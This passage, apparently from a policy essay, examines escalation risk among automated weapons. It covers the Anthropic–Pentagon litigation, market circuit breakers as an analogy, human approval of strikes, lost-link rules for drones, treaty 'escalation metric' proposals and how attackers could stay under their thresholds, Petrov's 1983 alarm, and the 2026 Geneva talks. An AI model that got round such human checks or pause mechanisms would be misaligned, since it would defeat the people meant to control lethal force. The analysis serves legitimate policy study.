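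On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. He did so under two laws. The district court struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other by 2 to 1 on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, who found that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

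According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. The litigation is about what the government may do to a supplier, and neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon. The appeals court's majority left it to the President and the defense secretary to weigh such risks.

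### Doubts about the value of speed

Scharre takes the race argument seriously but cautions that automated units can react faster than headquarters can direct them. Commanders want forces that carry out a plan, and such units may win a skirmish in the wrong place or start one that nobody wanted. If so, the game's payoff of 4 for automating alone is too high for many kinds of operation.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI performs well when it has plenty of relevant data and the institutions using it agree on what they want from it, but that war tends to destroy both conditions. Missile defense nearly meets them, because the physics of flight does not change and everyone on the ship wants the missile stopped. In most fighting, the enemy tries to make past data misleading, and officials may disagree about what would count as success. Newer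 models cope with disorder much better than older military software did, which weakens the point about data, but governments would still have to decide what they are fighting for, however much the models improved.

Human decisions often determine how fast a conflict moves, even in computer networks, where a flash war is most plausible. Breaking into a well-defended military network can take months, and officials who have gained access may hesitate to use it because an attack can reveal how they got in. Automation can shorten the preparation, but officials may still hesitate for the same reason.

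Armed forces can also take back decisions they have delegated to machines. The US Air Force did so during the 2003 Iraq war, when it restricted Patriot launches after the system shot down a second friendly aircraft. By then the danger of mistaken launches had become impossible to ignore. A force under heavy bombardment would find it much harder to impose such limits.

Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article on autonomous weapons and deterrence, considers the effects of higher speed and reduced human control, and stresses how little anyone knows about what these weapons will be able to do. That uncertainty could lead to either restraint or deployment. Commanders who cannot predict how their own weapons will behave have a reason to hold them back, but a government that cannot tell how good its rival's weapons are may assume the worst and deploy its own even if it distrusts them.

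## What could stop an automated exchange

A government that automates its forces because it fears a rival still has good reason to want a way to stop them. Financial exchanges have a similar safeguard, the circuit breaker, which automatically halts trading when prices move too fast. Exchanges have used circuit breakers often enough to leave a record of their use.

### How markets halt a fall

In the crash of May 6, 2010, E-mini futures trading paused at 2:45:28 p.m., when the contract reached its low for the day. IFM (2011), a training institute for the futures industry, explains that for five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. The exchange designed the pause for moments when buyers are so scarce that each standing sell order could push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, new offers to buy could accumulate before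 sellers used them up.

Selling pressure then eased and prices began to recover, according to a summary of the regulators' findings in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But the mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51. It had about 40,000 contracts left at the pause, so it must have sold them in about six minutes, at more than twice its earlier pace, while the price was rising. The pause seems to have worked by bringing buyers back, since the largest seller did not withdraw. The five-second pause was too short for most people to find out what was happening, so the recovery is not evidence that time to think helps.

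Longer trading halts are a better test of that. The New York Stock Exchange introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. They did not trigger during the 2010 flash crash, and regulators then added circuit breakers for single stocks. Under the current market-wide rule, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops US share trading for 15 minutes, with further thresholds at 13 and 20 percent. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The industry's Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. That is encouraging, but the industry was judging its own rule, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved without the halts.

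It is harder to tell whether circuit breakers on single stocks help. According to Scharre, they tripped more than 1,000 times across several exchanges on August 24, 2015, compared with a handful on an average day. That count indicates how disorderly the market was, but it doesn't show whether trading would have been worse without the halts.

A halt can also do damage if it covers only part of a market. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a stock when its price moved sharply, but other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' hypothesis that this made the disruption worse. Sellers who met a delay in New York could send their orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. The regulators had not measured the effect, but the reasoning is sound and also applies to war.

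### No referee in war

A financial exchange can stop all its traders at once because every trade goes through its computers. Scharre considers this an important difference from war, where no arbiter can make all sides stop.

One side can still pause on its own, and this may end the exchange if the other side's machines are only reacting. Either bookseller could have ended the price spiral on Amazon, and if two drone swarms had mistaken each other for attackers, one might stop firing once the other did. But if the other side meant to attack, a pause lets it fire unopposed, and the commander who has to choose may not know whether the other side is attacking or only reacting.

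Suppose *q* is the probability that the exchange is an accident, *L* the harm that a pause would prevent in that case, and *D* the harm from pausing under a real attack. Pausing is the better choice when *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *D*, which means when

*q* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

If *L* is ten times *D*, a 10 percent chance of an accident is enough to justify a pause. If pausing could lose the war, so that *D* is as large as *L*, a pause is justified only if the commander thinks an accident is more likely than not. A government can make pausing easier by reducing *D* in advance, for example by keeping its missile defenses on while it holds back counterattacks.

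Asking the other side whether it has attacked has fewer drawbacks than pausing, but the answer may not resolve much. Scharre notes that Soviet leaders could have called Washington on a hotline during the false alarm of 1983. But American officials would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one.

### A person between attacks

With no outside authority to halt an exchange, Scharre relies mainly on a person who approves each shot. In a tightly coupled system, a term he takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, one step triggers the next with little chance for anyone to intervene. An operator, such as the one who presses the button on C-RAM, makes the system less tightly coupled because one mistaken shot no longer leads directly to another.

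If drones are a kilometer apart, with 20 seconds of flight and five minutes for each human decision, ten rounds take about 53 minutes. If each decision takes one second, they take three and a half minutes. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton object that people in the loop may only delay escalation, and could even worsen it by adding uncertainty. Each approval can indeed seem reasonable to the person who gives it, because the enemy has just fired. But a circuit breaker works mostly by causing delay, and in 53 minutes a head of government can learn of the clash and call it off.

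Delay is also risky, because a side that takes five minutes to answer an opponent that takes one second may have no drones left to send. Scharre thinks the delay could often be short, because the operator would only authorize targets and the weapon would do the rest.

During the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, a person stopped an attack within seconds. An American F-15E crew launched a weapon at a suspected Serbian radar, and one officer steered it using the infrared picture from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

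That officer had about nine seconds, not much more than a ship's crew facing a fast missile. But unlike the Patriot operator who approved the shot at the British Tornado in 2003, the officer could see the target itself. A simple task also helps, and recognizing a church takes less time than choosing a good chess move. Scharre observes that when each chess move had to come within 30 to 60 seconds, a human partner added nothing to a computer and could introduce errors.

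### When the link to the operator fails

A person can approve or recall an attack only while the link to the weapon works, and an enemy will try to jam that link. Scharre describes three rules that an uncrewed vehicle could follow once it loses contact.

| Rule | Attacks targets approved earlier | Uses lethal force in self-defense | Attacks new targets it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | No |
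| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes, within limits | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two fail-safe forces that have lost contact can't draw each other into a loop, because neither answers an attack with lethal force. Two fail-dangerous drones patrolling the same strait could start a loop if each mistook the other's defensive shot for an attack, but the fight would probably stay between vehicles within range of each other. Fail-deadly forces could spread the fight to new targets while nobody could call them off.

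Requiring a fleet to hold fire when it is jammed is the best rule for preventing escalation, but also the easiest to exploit. Jamming becomes the obvious first move for an attacker, and a navy that expects this has a reason to prefer a more dangerous rule. Scharre suggests keeping people in crewed vehicles near the uncrewed ones, since jam-resistant radio works over limited distances. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, warn that even a cautious rule, such as programming a drone to fly home when it loses contact, does not guarantee control. They point to an American stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011.

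### A pause by treaty

Brown, an infantry battalion commander, and Gould and Hamilton, who have worked in finance, propose something closer to a real market halt. They would build an "escalation metric" from measures such as the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Arms treaties would require every military AI system to include a circuit breaker tied to the metric. If fighting escalated too fast, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

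Measurement is the first difficulty. A stock exchange can measure prices directly because it carries out every trade. In a battle, unless some outside body could watch everything, each side would have to estimate the metric from its own sensors. If the breaker trips at a score of 100, and A's sensors put the score at 105 while B's put it at 95, A's weapons stop and B's do not. A then pauses alone, which the treaty was supposed to prevent. The proposed ingredients of the metric also change slowly. Ten rounds between automated network defenses could take 20 seconds, and neither side could open a new front or call up more troops in that time.

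Verification would be even harder. The three writers cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent, but its inspectors can look for chemicals and the equipment that makes them. A circuit breaker would be software, which a government could remove after an inspection. Horowitz and colleagues raise a similar problem with deterrence, which is that a state that automated its nuclear retaliation would struggle to prove this to an enemy.

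An attacker who knows the threshold can also stay below it. If the breaker trips at 100 strikes an hour, an attacker could launch 90 an hour for ten hours, 900 in all, without triggering a pause. Or the attacker could seize an island quickly and let the breaker delay the counterattack. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposal partly addresses this. Its metric would register subtler aggression, and defenders could respond in proportion, though the proposal accepts that they might suffer short-term defeats. But proportionate responses can restart the loop. If each side overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20 percent and responds accordingly, the violence grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 each round, or about sixfold over five rounds.

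The most practical part of the proposal, which needs no treaty, is for the Pentagon's digital and AI office to simulate escalation and test circuit breakers. A country could use the results to set thresholds above which its own forces would need a person's approval for each further attack.

### What Petrov knew

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet warning system falsely reported five missiles with the highest level of confidence. A siren sounded, and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Soviet doctrine required Petrov to report an attack, but he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

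Petrov had no better sensors than the machine, but he knew that the computer system was new and that a first strike has to cripple the other side's ability to retaliate, which five missiles could not do. Suppose, with invented figures, that the alarm alone made an attack ten times as likely as a fault. If so few missiles would appear in 1 percent of attacks but 50 percent of faults, the low count divides those odds by 50, and a fault becomes five times as likely as an attack. A programmer could build this reasoning into the software, but an enemy who learned of the rule could start with five missiles and have the attack dismissed as a fault.

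Petrov's case is weaker evidence for human judgment than its fame suggests. He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", so another officer might well have followed doctrine. No one knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a screen showing only what the satellites had measured, a "flash", would have helped whoever was on duty by leaving the interpretation to the officer.

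Better sensors might have prevented the alarm. Horowitz and colleagues argue more broadly that automation in nuclear operations could reduce false alarms and give leaders more time to decide. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and sending out launch orders takes 10, leaders have 20 minutes to decide. Sending the orders in 2 minutes would give them 28, though it may also remove steps at which someone could stop an accident.

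According to former Soviet officers, a Soviet system called Perimeter was meant to relieve the country's leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning, since retaliation would follow even if they were dead. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it could not reach the military's General Staff, it would wait between 15 minutes and an hour and then give officers in a bunker the authority to launch. Accounts differ on whether it ever entered service.

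Whether better sensors lead to fewer false alarms depends partly on which error a government fears more. A warning system can usually be set to miss fewer attacks, but it will then raise more false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues write that American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack that destroys their nuclear forces. A government that worries more about missing an attack may use better sensors to react sooner.

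### What governments have accepted and refused

Governments have gone furthest in committing to human control where nuclear weapons are concerned. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements without inspections. The 2022 pledge plausibly covers a warning post like Petrov's, while the US–China statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Neither limits the drones or network defenses that could draw two countries into a crisis where someone has to make that decision.

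Talks on autonomous weapons have produced less. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty ratified by 128 countries. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating new rules this year. A week-long conference in Geneva ended on November 21 with an agreement only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

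*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m. it still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants binding rules, but even the UN's disarmament chief, who called the outcome a "significant achievement", conceded that the glass could look half empty.

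The Geneva agreement places no limit on machines reacting to machines. Earlier drafts focused on clarifying and codifying international humanitarian law, which judges an attack partly by whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Two swarms that fired only at each other over open sea could comply with that law and still start a war. A binding rule that a person must approve each attack would slow such an exchange, even if it were written only to protect civilians, but the countries in Geneva did not commit to one.
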